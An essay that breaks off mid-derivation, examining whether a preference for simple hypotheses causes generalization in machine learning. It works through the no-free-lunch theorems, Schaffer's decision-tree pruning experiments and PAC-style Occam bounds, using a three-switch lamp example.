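# Is simplicity itself the cause of generalization in machine learning?

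## What does it mean to say that simplicity makes a learner generalize?

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, the simpler of two explanations is better. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simplicity* calls his link to the modern versions tenuous. In machine learning, the principle is usually practical advice to pick the simplest rule that fits the data, on the grounds that it will predict new data best.

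People still disagree about whether that advice is sound and, when it works, whether simplicity is the reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that there is no "serious foundation" for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, say that a bias towards simple functions, combined with structured data, is a key to the success of neural networks. These positions may be compatible, because both "simplicity" and the claim that it helps have several meanings in this literature.

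### Fitting the data and predicting new cases

In supervised learning, a learner receives a training set of examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels, and returns a hypothesis, which is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. In Pedro Domingos's (2012) example of a spam filter, the input is a list of which dictionary words occur in an email, and the label is "spam" or "not spam".

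The training error of a hypothesis is the fraction of training examples that it labels wrongly. Its generalization error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh case. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical framework for these questions, makes this precise by assuming that a fixed but unknown probability distribution produces both the training examples and the fresh cases, each drawn independently. The learner can compute the training error. What anyone wants from it is a low generalization error. (A fresh draw can happen to repeat a training input, so some authors count only the errors on inputs absent from the training set, the off-training-set error.)

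A small example shows why the two errors can differ. Three switches control a lamp, and someone has recorded whether the lamp is on for four of the eight possible settings. We write 1 for on and 0 for off.

| Switches 1, 2, 3 | Lamp | Rule A: copy switch 1 | Rule B: on when switches 2 and 3 differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
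| 0 0 1 | unseen | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | unseen | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | unseen | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | unseen | 1 | 0 |

Both rules have zero training error, and they disagree on every unseen setting. The four unseen settings allow 2⁴ = 16 labelings, so sixteen rules fit the record, and the record alone gives no reason to choose among them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of these rules over another. Most people would choose Rule A because it looks simpler, and a learner that does the same has a simplicity bias. The target function is the true rule, here the lamp's actual wiring. A learner with this simplicity bias predicts all four unseen settings correctly if switch 1 is wired straight to the lamp, but gets all four wrong if the wiring compares switches 2 and 3.

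Mingard and colleagues trained networks on what amounts to the same problem with seven switches, which gives 128 possible inputs. A training set of 64 leaves 2⁶⁴ rules that fit it perfectly, about 2 × 10¹⁹. Nearly all of them predict the remaining inputs badly, so a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing.

### Three things called simplicity

Philosophers distinguish elegance (the number and conciseness of a theory's principles) from parsimony (the number of kinds of thing the theory posits). Machine learning researchers mostly use something like elegance, and they have at least three ways of measuring it.

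Description length is the number of bits in the shortest way to write a hypothesis in a fixed code. Rule A is shorter than Rule B in ordinary English, partly because of the vocabulary. Suppose the control panel instead reported three other facts: whether switches 2 and 3 differ, whether an odd number of switches is on, and the position of switch 3. These facts determine the position of every switch, so no information is lost. Rule B now copies a single reported fact, while Rule A becomes "on when the first two reported facts differ". Rule B is now the shorter rule, although each rule's predictions are unchanged. Sterkenburg (2023) makes the general point in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, someone can design another language in which it is complex.

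Kolmogorov complexity replaces the hand-made code with a programming language. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, which here is the rule's full list of answers. Any regularity that a program can exploit will shorten the description, so the measure is much more general than a code invented for lamps. It still depends on the language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another changes every object's complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. The constant hardly matters for a very large object, but it can determine which of two rules counts as simpler when each is a table of eight answers. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so experimenters use substitutes. Mingard and colleagues write each seven-switch rule as a string of 128 bits and score it with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv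 compression, the family of methods behind zip files. They report that other complexity measures give similar results on this problem.

Capacity is a property of a whole hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses a learner can choose from. It measures how many labelings of a set of inputs the class can produce. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labeling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The class of three rules "copy switch 1", "copy switch 2" and "copy switch 3" has VC dimension 1, because two inputs have four possible labelings and three rules can produce at most three of them. The class of all 256 rules on three switches shatters the set of all eight inputs, so its VC dimension is 8.

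Capacity depends only on the predictions the hypotheses make, not on how they are written down, which is why Sterkenburg considers it a robust measure of simplicity for classes. However, it doesn't measure the simplicity of individual hypotheses, so it can't be used to call Rule A simpler than Rule B. It can also give a different answer from counting parameters. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable parameter, α, but as a class of classifiers they have infinite VC dimension.

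### Short codes and high priors

Talk of description lengths and talk of probabilities turn out to be interchangeable. A prior is a set of weights P(h) given to the hypotheses before any data come in. If L(h) is the length in bits of the codeword for hypothesis h, the correspondence is

L(h) = −log₂ P(h).

To see why, suppose that no codeword in a code is the beginning of another, and generate bits by flipping a fair coin. The flips have a 2^(−L) chance of producing a particular codeword of L bits. A sequence of flips can begin with at most one codeword, so these chances add up to no more than 1 and can serve as prior weights. Conversely, for any set of weights that adds up to 1 or less, there is a code with matching lengths, after rounding up to whole bits. A learner whose code uses 3 bits for Rule A (a weight of 1/8) and 7 bits for Rule B (a weight of 1/128) therefore behaves as though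 Rule A were sixteen times as probable at the outset.

By Bayes' rule, the weight of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gives to the data. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum of the bits for the hypothesis and the bits for the data given the hypothesis. Minimizing that sum is the minimum description length principle, which *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes as one implementation of Occam's razor in machine learning. When the labels contain no noise, as with the lamp, every rule that fits gives the data probability 1, so the prior alone determines the relative weights of those rules.

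Because the correspondence between priors and codes runs both ways, every prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code. A learner that favours Rule B also minimizes description length, in the code that its own prior defines. So saying that a learner "prefers short descriptions" has no content until someone fixes the code on independent grounds, for example by choosing a programming language before looking at the problem.

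### Domingos's two razors

Domingos argued in "Occam's Two Razors" (1998), and in a longer article the following year, that machine learning researchers had conflated two versions of Occam's razor. The tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery quotes his definitions. Under the first, the simpler of two models with the same generalization error is preferable "because simplicity is desirable in itself". Under the second, the simpler of two models with the same *training* error is preferable "because it is likely to have lower generalization error".

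Occam's razor has two versions. In the first, two models predict new cases equally well, and the simpler one is preferred because it loses no accuracy and is easier to read, check and run. Domingos accepted this version and thought hardly anyone would object to it. In the accuracy version, the only one in serious dispute, two models have the same training error, and the simpler one is preferred because it is likely to predict new cases better. Domingos held that this version, taken literally, is false, citing theoretical arguments and a series of experiments.

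*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defends the razor against Domingos's charge of falsehood by describing it as a strategy, "choose simple models at small sample sizes", which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks the razor must include the claim that the world is simple. The razor is still open to dispute, though, because the strategy is supposed to be clever on the grounds that it typically leads to better predictions of future data, and that claim can be wrong.

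### What the causal claim could mean

The claim that a learner generalizes well *because of* its simplicity bias could mean any of three things.

On an unconditional reading, simplicity helps whatever the data are like, so someone who knew nothing about the lamp's wiring would still do better to bet on Rule A. The standard objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that no learner beats another on unseen cases when all possible target functions are weighted equally.

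On a conditional reading, simplicity helps a learner generalize when the target function is itself simple by the measure the learner uses. The cause of generalization is then the match between the hypotheses the learner favours and the target functions that actually occur. The philosopher Elliott Sober takes a related view of science in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that appeals to parsimony always rest on local background assumptions, and that what justifies them in one field may have nothing in common with what justifies them in another.

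Simplicity might instead merely accompany whatever makes a learner generalize. The usual candidate for the real cause is the small size of the hypothesis class. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ bit strings of length n or less, so a learner restricted to short descriptions has few hypotheses to choose from, and that may be why it generalizes. In a 1978 passage that Sterkenburg quotes, the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the role of simplicity in his own results linking it to credibility "only incidental to the analysis", since an arbitrary set with equally many hypotheses would have given the same results.

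For a long time, the incidental reading came with a simple explanation, that learners generalize because they choose from a small class of hypotheses. Deep learning does not fit this explanation. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. As Mingard and colleagues recount, the network reached 100 per cent training accuracy with the correct labels, and did so again with random ones. A class that can fit random labels on that many pictures is very large by any measure of capacity. Yet the same kind of network predicts new pictures well when trained on the correct labels, though it can do no better than chance when trained on random ones. Since the class was the same in both cases, its size alone cannot explain the success. Something must steer training towards good hypotheses within the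 class, and a bias towards simple ones became a leading candidate.

Experiments can distinguish these readings by changing the learner's preference for simplicity while holding the data fixed, or by changing the data from simple target functions to complex ones while holding the learner fixed. If simplicity helps unconditionally, weakening the preference should reduce accuracy on every sort of target. If it helps only when it matches the target, weakening it should reduce accuracy on simple targets, but the effect should shrink or even reverse as the targets grow more complex. If simplicity is incidental, accuracy should follow the other factor when an experiment varies the two separately.

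The preference is much the harder of the two to change. Mingard and colleagues concede that earlier work, some of it their own, could not significantly alter a network's simplicity bias and so could not rule out some other property of the network as the real cause. They therefore used a type of network (one with "tanh" units) in which a wider spread of initial random weights weakens the bias. They could then run both tests on the seven-switch problem, where the experimenter also chooses the target function and knows how complex it is. The method is ingenious, but changing a preference settles the matter only to the extent that nothing else relevant changes along with it. Widening the spread of the weights also makes the network's outputs for similar inputs less alike, and a sceptic could say that the experiment varied this rather than simplicity as such.

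## What do the no-free-lunch theorems say about preferring simple hypotheses?

The original no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning, two proofs from the mid-1990s, rest on assumptions that people have argued about ever since. Under those assumptions, preferring simple hypotheses gives a learner no advantage on problems that nobody knows anything about, so simplicity does not help on every kind of data.

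Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, showed that whatever a learner gains over guessing in some learning situations, it loses in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners in pairs. For any learners A and B, the target functions on which A does better balance those on which B does better, when each is weighted by the size of the difference. One of his pairs was cross-validation and "anti-cross-validation". Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back part of the data and picks the method that predicts it best, whereas anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst. By Wolpert's theorem, neither procedure is better on average.

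Both theorems count only off-training-set error, because ordinary error includes the training examples, which a learner can get right by memorizing them. Both also treat every mistake as equally bad. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert (1995) showed that learners differ on average under other measures, such as squared error. If the labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, predicting either one gives an average squared error of ½, whereas predicting ½ always gives (½)² = ¼. Hedging between the labels therefore lowers the average error, but this is no reason to favor simple rules.

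The no-free-lunch theorems depend mainly on the assumption of a uniform average, which gives every possible target function equal weight. This assumption covers only how inputs get their labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the original proofs allow any distribution over the inputs.

### Six settings seen, two unseen

In a longer record for the same three-switch lamp, someone has tried six of the eight settings, and the lamp was off every time. The two untried settings are 1 1 0 and 1 1 1, so there are four ways to complete the table. A simple learner predicts that the lamp stays off in both, while a contrary learner predicts that it comes on in both.

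| Lamp at 1 1 0 | Lamp at 1 1 1 | Simple learner's accuracy | Contrary learner's accuracy | Equal weights | Tilted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, both learners average 50 per cent. So does a learner that predicts 0 and then 1, or 1 and then 0. Each learner is completely right in one row, half right in two and completely wrong in one, so the spread of results is also the same. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a similar table about bowls of oatmeal, adapted from Giraud-Carrier and Provost (2005).

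If the completion 0, 0 instead has probability 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the simple learner's expected accuracy becomes 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 80 per cent, and the contrary learner's falls to 20 per cent. These accuracies changed only because the probabilities of the completions did. The learners, their predictions and the six recorded cases are the same as before.

If the 0.7 went to the completion 1, 1 instead, the scores would swap. This is plausible, since someone might have wired switches 1 and 2 in series, so that the lamp needs both, and the record might contain no setting with both on. Anyone who knew how people usually wire lamps would have good reason to doubt the simpler rule, "the lamp never comes on", but that reason would come from their knowledge of lamps.

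### Error as a measure of match

Wolpert has a general expression for what the example shows. In its later form, in Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, it gives the probability of each possible level of error. Averaging over those levels gives the expected error after training data d:

E(error | d) = Σ_h Σ_f P(h|d) P(f|d) Err(h, f)

Here P(h|d) is the probability that the learner returns hypothesis h when trained on d, and P(f|d) is the probability that f is the true target function, given d. Err(h, f) is the share of unseen inputs on which h and f disagree, weighted by how often each input occurs. P(h|d) describes only the learner, and P(f|d) describes only the world.

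Expected error is low when the learner gives high probability to hypotheses that agree with the probable targets. Wolpert describes this as how "aligned" the learner is with the real world, and "match" has the same meaning here. The sum has no separate term for simplicity, so a simplicity bias can reduce error only by shifting P(h|d) towards hypotheses that agree with the probable targets. Any other bias that produced the same P(h|d) would reduce error just as much.

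The simple learner in the lamp example always returns the hypothesis that predicts 0, 0, so its P(h|d) is 1 for that hypothesis and 0 for all others. Its expected error with the tilted weights is 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, which agrees with the 80 per cent above.

To prove the no-free-lunch theorem, suppose all target functions are equally probable before training and the labels contain no noise. After training, all the targets that fit the data are still equally probable. For every unseen input, half of these targets give the label 0 and half give the label 1, so any hypothesis has probability ½ of being wrong about it. The sum over f is therefore ½ for every h. Since the learner's probabilities P(h|d) add up to 1, the total is also ½, whatever those probabilities are.

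### What pruning does to a decision tree

A year before the conservation law, Schaffer had argued in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* (1993) for the same conclusion about pruning decision trees, a popular way of preferring simplicity. A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests, each depending on the result of the last. A large tree can overfit, meaning that it fits noisy training data very closely but predicts new cases badly. To avoid this, researchers would grow a large tree and then prune some of its branches. They often wrote as if pruning were a statistical improvement that should help on any problem.

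Schaffer compares this with predicting the next flip of a bent coin after some practice flips. Doubling the number of practice flips improves the chance of a correct prediction, however the coin is bent. But predicting heads whenever at least a third of the practice flips were heads helps if most of the coins one meets favour heads, and hurts otherwise. Schaffer claims that pruning is like lowering the threshold for heads, in that it helps only when it suits the problems at hand.

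He tested this with artificial problems in which five true-or-false attributes, giving 32 possible inputs, determined a true-or-false class. In each trial, he flipped each class label with probability 0.1 to simulate noise, then trained two strategies on the same 50 cases. One strategy kept the full tree, while the other used cross-validation to decide how much of the tree to prune, following the CART program. He ran 25 trials for each kind of target and compared the strategies in the trials where their trees differed in accuracy.

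| True rule | Trials that differed | Won by pruning strategy | Its average accuracy | Average accuracy of full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy attribute 1 | 18 | 18 | 0.900 | 0.824 |
| Attribute 1, or both 2 and 3 | 17 | 16 | 0.854 | 0.796 |
| Parity (an odd number of attributes are true) | 5 | 0 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| A new random rule in each trial | 5 | 1 | 0.745 | 0.790 |

Pruning helped a great deal on the first two rules, which small trees can represent, but it hurt on parity, which needs a full tree with 32 leaves. Five trials are not many, but the pattern got clearer when Schaffer added more noise. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the full tree won all 17 parity trials in which the two strategies differed. With a fifth of the labels flipped and random rules, it won 11 out of 12. This goes against the usual intuition that simpler models are better for noisy data.

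Schaffer also has an argument about random rules that doesn't depend on the number of trials. Picking a rule at random from all the possible ones is the same as filling in a table of 32 answers by flipping a fair coin for each row. Even a thousand examples of the second row therefore don't help you predict the first. The best strategy is to learn by rote, predicting for each input whichever label it had most often in the training data. Pruning makes the tree give one answer to inputs it previously treated separately. Where this changes a prediction, it replaces the best available guess with a worse one. So if all rules are equally likely and only the labels are noisy, any pruning method of the usual kind loses accuracy on average, whatever the size of the training set.

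This is consistent with the theorem that all learners tie, because the theorem concerns unseen inputs, while Schaffer measured accuracy over all 32 inputs, including those in the training set. Fifty random draws cover about four-fifths of the inputs on average, and pruning lowers accuracy on these by overruling labels the learner has already seen. On the inputs it hasn't seen, no strategy can beat a coin flip. Wolpert (1993), in *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, analysed Schaffer's claims formally and found them valid, but warned that some of the experiments need careful interpretation.

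Schaffer then changed the vocabulary instead of the rule. Suppose each case is described by different attributes, one of which is whether an odd number of the original attributes are true. Parity is then as simple as "copy attribute 1", and pruning should help with it just as much. When he gave "copy attribute 1" a randomly chosen vocabulary in every trial, with a fifth of the labels flipped, the full tree did better in all seven trials where the strategies differed. For rules that gave the same answer for 28 of the 32 inputs, pruning did better in all 19 trials where the strategies differed, since such a lopsided rule tends to have a fairly small tree in most vocabularies. For other rules, whether pruning helps depends on how someone chose to describe the cases as well as on the cases themselves.

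Schaffer did find an advantage for pruning in one experiment where the rules were random. He corrupted the attributes as well as the labels, flipping each with probability 0.2, and pruning won 14 of the 20 trials in which the strategies differed. A plausible explanation is that an input in the data may be a neighbouring input with one attribute misrecorded. Neighbouring inputs would then share labels more often than chance would allow, and this smoothness would favour a simpler tree. The result depended on the kind of corruption. When the errors struck all five attributes of a case together, the strategies were practically level (8 to 7), and when Schaffer replaced whole cases with random ones, the full tree won 11 out of 14.

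Schaffer accepted that pruning had often worked, and didn't conclude that people should stop. He took its success as evidence that the problems people give to decision trees are a small and special subset of all possible problems, and advised finding out what is special about them. He gave a partial answer in *Sparse Data and the Effect of Overfitting Avoidance in Decision Tree Induction*, where he found that pruning could raise or lower accuracy depending on how much training data there was relative to the complexity of the relationship being learned. He found this both in an artificial domain and on data from a public repository of machine learning problems.

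### A version without the average

The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) has a no-free-lunch theorem that makes no assumption about how probable different targets are. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report it, if the training set contains at most half of the possible inputs, then for every learner there is a task on which its expected error is at least ¼, although another learner has no error on the same task. Unlike in Wolpert's theorem, error here includes inputs that the learner has already seen.

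The usual proof still uses the uniform average, but only as a step in the argument. It averages the learner's error over every possible labeling of a set of inputs twice the size of the training set. The learner has not seen at least half of these inputs, and on those it is wrong half the time on average, so its average error is at least ¼. At least one labeling must therefore give an error of at least ¼. That labeling is the task on which the learner fails, while another learner that always outputs that labeling makes no errors on it.

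This theorem is much weaker than Wolpert's. It rules out a learner that is good at everything, but leaves open whether some learners are better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an example of this difference from Belot (2021), on predicting endless sequences of bits. In that setting, every learner has a rival that succeeds wherever that learner does and in other situations too, so there are better and better learners but no best one.

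Either theorem is enough to show that Occam's razor alone does not guarantee low off-training-set error. Any proof that a simplicity bias leads to low error must assume something about the target functions, even if the assumption is unstated. The same kind of assumption would be needed to justify a preference for complicated rules, or for rules whose names come early in the alphabet.

The theorems don't imply that simplicity is useless in practice. That would follow only if real target functions were spread evenly, or nearly evenly, over all the possible ones, and neither theorem gives any reason to think they are. In a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Wolpert says he is not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world". He says some algorithms tend to do better there because targets are not uniformly distributed.

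### Is the uniform average a neutral starting point?

Giving every target function the same weight is a very strong assumption, though it can look like the modest choice for someone who knows nothing. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept that Schaffer's conservation law is true, but argue that adding up performance over all targets regardless of their probability is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. In such a universe, someone who had seen the lamp stay off at a million settings should still give it a fifty-fifty chance of being off at the next one. Learning there is impossible by definition, so all learners do equally well.

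Giving every target function the same weight is a strong assumption. With seven switches there are 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible target functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of these can have a description of 100 bits or less, in any fixed code, so uniform weights give them a combined probability below 2⁻²⁷, or about one in 134 million. Someone who adopts these weights is nearly certain, before seeing any data, that the target has no description even a quarter shorter than its full table of answers. Schurz (2017), whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, calls people who start from such an assumption "strongly biased" for the same reason.

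Defenders of the theorems can answer that exact uniformity isn't necessary, a point made by Giraud-Carrier and Provost. Rao and colleagues show that a wider family of distributions also conserves performance. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that all of these distributions must have a certain symmetry, so the result may still come from assuming a world unfavorable to learning.

Giraud-Carrier and Provost respond to the theorems by stating what machine learning assumes. Their "weak assumption" is that the process that presents us with learning problems does not make all targets equally likely. Their "strong assumption" is that we know the actual distribution, explicitly or implicitly, at least to a useful approximation. The weak assumption can't justify a preference for simplicity by itself. A distribution that gives the completion 1, 1 a probability of 0.7 also isn't uniform, and the simple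 learner does badly under it. Wolpert makes the same point about the analogous theorem for search algorithms, where knowing that the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't help you choose an algorithm. To justify choosing the simple learner, you need something like the strong assumption, with simple targets among the probable ones.

In 1996 he also tried to show that the uniform distribution has a special status. If you don't know which distribution over targets is right, you could average over all of them, and by symmetry the average is uniform. In the lamp example, averaging evenly over every way of dividing the probability among the four completions gives each of them ¼. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that an even average over distributions needs a justification just as much as an even average over targets did. They also object to Wolpert's demand that users of a learning algorithm prove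 that the world suits it. They think the burden is on him to justify the uniform distribution, or any distribution over learning situations at all.

Wolpert's critics seem right that ignorance doesn't single out the uniform distribution. But that dispute is about who has to justify which assumptions. Both sides agree that when a simplicity bias succeeds, it does so because the targets it meets are not uniformly distributed and the bias suits their actual distribution.

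### What Wolpert now takes the theorems to mean

Wolpert's 2020 chapter puts much less weight on the uniform distribution. He writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating it. He now describes it as a tool for proving results about non-uniform distributions and for comparing algorithms without assuming anything about the distribution of problems. He says the primary significance of the theorem about search algorithms is that an algorithm that does particularly well on one set of problems must do correspondingly badly on all the others. The formula in which performance depends on alignment holds for any distribution of problems.

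He uses the theorems to criticize several arguments for Occam's razor. The "Bayesian Occam's razor" compares whole models instead of individual targets, and he says its assumption is hidden in how people define the models. Another argument starts from a prior that favours short programs. He regards this argument as consistent with his theorems because the prior is itself an assumption about targets. But he also mentions his own 1990 result that a particular form of Occam's razor follows if one assumes only that one's algorithm does better on average as it gets more data. This is still an assumption, but it claims much less than that the world is simple.

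Wolpert is less comfortable about cross-validation. He says it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and hard to produce targets on which it wins, although the theorem guarantees that they exist. He speculates that the explanation may lie in the relative sizes of wins and losses. The theorems allow one learner to win by a lot on a few targets and lose by a little on many, as long as the two learners' averages are equal. If a learner's losses were always small, that might be a reason to prefer it without knowing anything about the distribution of targets. Nobody had worked this out when he wrote, and he raised the idea for cross-validation, not for simplicity.

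### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply differently, accepting the mathematics but questioning what counts as a learning algorithm. In the theorems, a learner is a function that takes data and returns a hypothesis, which they call a "data-only" algorithm. But many standard methods can't return anything without a second input, a model, which the user supplies to express what they are willing to assume about the problem. For a Bayesian method, the model comes with a prior. For empirical risk minimization, which returns the hypothesis that makes the fewest training errors, the model is a hypothesis class.

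A method of this kind can have a guarantee relative to its model. Suppose the hypothesis class F is finite, and the n training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. Then empirical risk minimization, which picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, has an expected error at most √(ln|F| / (2n)) above that of the best hypothesis in F. With a million hypotheses and a thousand examples, the bound is about 8 percentage points. It holds for every possible target. If a method instead picks the hypothesis with the most training errors, its expected error approaches that of the worst hypothesis in F at the same rate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an "aberration" to say that these two methods are equally justified.

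This is consistent with all learners tying on average. In a uniformly random world with a very large number of inputs, almost every hypothesis in a small class is wrong about half the time, so the best is nearly as bad as the worst. Empirical risk minimization does get close to the best hypothesis, as the bound guarantees, but that hypothesis is barely better than chance.

Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type usually count errors over all inputs, not just the unseen ones. He also objects that they fix the target and average over training sets, when in practice we know the training set and not the target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond to the first objection that the two ways of counting errors often give nearly the same result in practice. That seems fair when there are far more possible inputs than examples. But the guarantees are still only relative to the best hypothesis in F,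 which may itself be poor.

This reply leaves open which class of rules to use, as the lamp example shows. If the class contains only "never on" and "always on", empirical risk minimization chooses "never on" after the six recorded settings. If the class contains only "on when switches 1 and 2 are both on" and "always on", the method chooses the rule about switches 1 and 2. Each chosen rule is the best fit in its class, but the two disagree about both unseen settings. Sterkenburg later wrote that no model has an absolute justification, of the form "works well whenever".

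A preference for simple hypotheses usually enters through the choice of model, so this reply defends learning algorithms better than it defends Occam's razor. But it does change what a defence of the razor must show. Sterkenburg and Grünwald borrow Elliott Sober's objection to Hume that, although every inference from past to future needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. If Sober is right, people who use simple models don't have to show that the whole universe is simple, but they do need a reason to expect simplicity in the problem at hand, such as knowledge of how electricians wire lamps. That reason will rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that they can't end the regress.

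They also admit that their account fits deep learning less well. It works best when a user writes down a hypothesis class and then runs a separate method to search it. They say the method and the model are much harder to separate in a deep neural network. The size of the class can't explain such a network's success, so the assumptions that matter must come partly from the training procedure and the network's design, and no one wrote those assumptions down as a claim about the target function.

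## Do learning-theory guarantees show that simpler hypotheses predict better?

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, offered what looked like a mathematical proof of the principle. They showed that a learner will predict new cases well if it can always find, in a reasonable amount of time, a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits its data. They concluded that Occam's razor produces hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations". Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of an influential textbook, called the theorem a "formal justification" of the principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

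That setting is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A hypothesis is approximately correct if its error on new cases is at most a small number ε. The learner is probably approximately correct if it returns such a hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training examples. The examples are independent draws, as before, and in the basic version the labels contain no noise.

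### Counting the bad rules

Suppose a learner has N hypotheses to choose from, all fixed before any data come in, and returns one that fits all m training examples. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad hypothesis labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. There are at most N bad hypotheses, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"). The chance that any bad hypothesis fits the data is therefore at most

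N(1 − ε)^m ≤ N e^(−εm).

This is no more than δ as long as

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

If N = 2²⁰, the number of different 20-bit strings, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, then ln N is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.05 is about 369.4, so 370 examples are enough. The chance that one bad rule fits all 370 is about six in a billion, and the chance that any of a million bad rules does is less than one in a hundred. Each additional bit doubles the number of hypotheses but adds only about 14 to the number of examples needed.

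Suppose the lamp's control panel has twenty switches, which gives about a million settings, and the lamp comes on when certain switches are on and certain others are off. Kearns and Vazirani describe a simple learner for such rules. It starts with every possible condition (each switch must be on, each switch must be off) and removes any condition that fails in an example where the lamp was on. A rule can require each switch to be on, require it to be off or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ rules, or about 3.5 billion. By the formula, only 532 examples are enough for an error of at most 5 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

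However, this guarantee covers every rule in the class that fits the data. If a rule with two conditions and a rule with nineteen both fit, they have the same guarantee, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the shorter one to predict better.

### Long rules with the same guarantee

The derivation does not use the length of a hypothesis. A learner choosing among 2²⁰ rules that each take a million bits to describe would still need 370 examples. The only requirement is that the list of rules is fixed before the data are collected. Description length matters only because there are few short strings, so a learner limited to short hypotheses is choosing from a small class.

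Kearns and Vazirani treat having a short description as equivalent to belonging to a small class of rules, since every rule in a small class can be given a short codeword. But this is possible only in a code designed for that class, where a rule's codeword is short simply because the rule belongs to the class.

Pearl had made the same point in 1978, before the 1987 theorem, when he called simplicity "only incidental" to his own results. He said the results depend on how many different labelings of the sample the hypotheses can produce. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, quote this sentence from his 1978 paper: "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility."

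Pedro Domingos used this point against the accuracy version of the razor. In a 1999 passage that Sterkenburg quotes, he says that if someone picks a small set of hypotheses before looking at the data, and "by good fortune" one of them agrees closely with the data, the theorems show that it will probably do well on future data too. But the theorems don't help anyone choose the set, and they apply just as well to a small set of complicated hypotheses as to a small set of simple ones.

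The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible rules in a fixed order and keeps only those whose number is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 370 examples there are 73 such primes. The chance that any of these rules fits all the examples while having an error above 5 per cent is less than one in a million, so the guarantee is much stronger than for the 20-bit rules. Yet if the numbering runs from shorter programs to longer ones, the rule for p = 7 is a program of about 2.3 million bits. Shalizi concludes that the guarantee comes entirely from the small size of the search space.

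Ming Li, co-author of a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, has a reply to examples like this. He wrote that if a method favours a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must in fact be low, because there are only a few of them. His argument appears in *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*, a mailing-list thread that Gabriel Leuenberger started in 2024. It is correct for Shalizi's rules, because "the rule with serial number 7^(7^7)" is a short description, however long the program is when written out.

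It doesn't work for every short list, though. Suppose someone fills in 2²⁰ tables of answers for the twenty-switch panel by flipping coins. Almost all of these tables have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than a table could print it. Anyone who already has the list can use 20 bits to pick out any table on it, and Li could count that as simplicity relative to the list. But then "simple" would just mean "one of a few rules chosen in advance", and even the most convoluted rules anyone could find would be simple if they were put on a short list.

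### A bound for each hypothesis

A refinement of the argument does give shorter hypotheses a better guarantee. Instead of dividing the permitted risk δ equally among N hypotheses, give a hypothesis with an L-bit codeword the share 2^(−L)δ. The shares add up to no more than δ, just as the prior weights 2^(−L) add up to no more than 1. The same derivation then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m examples has an error of at most

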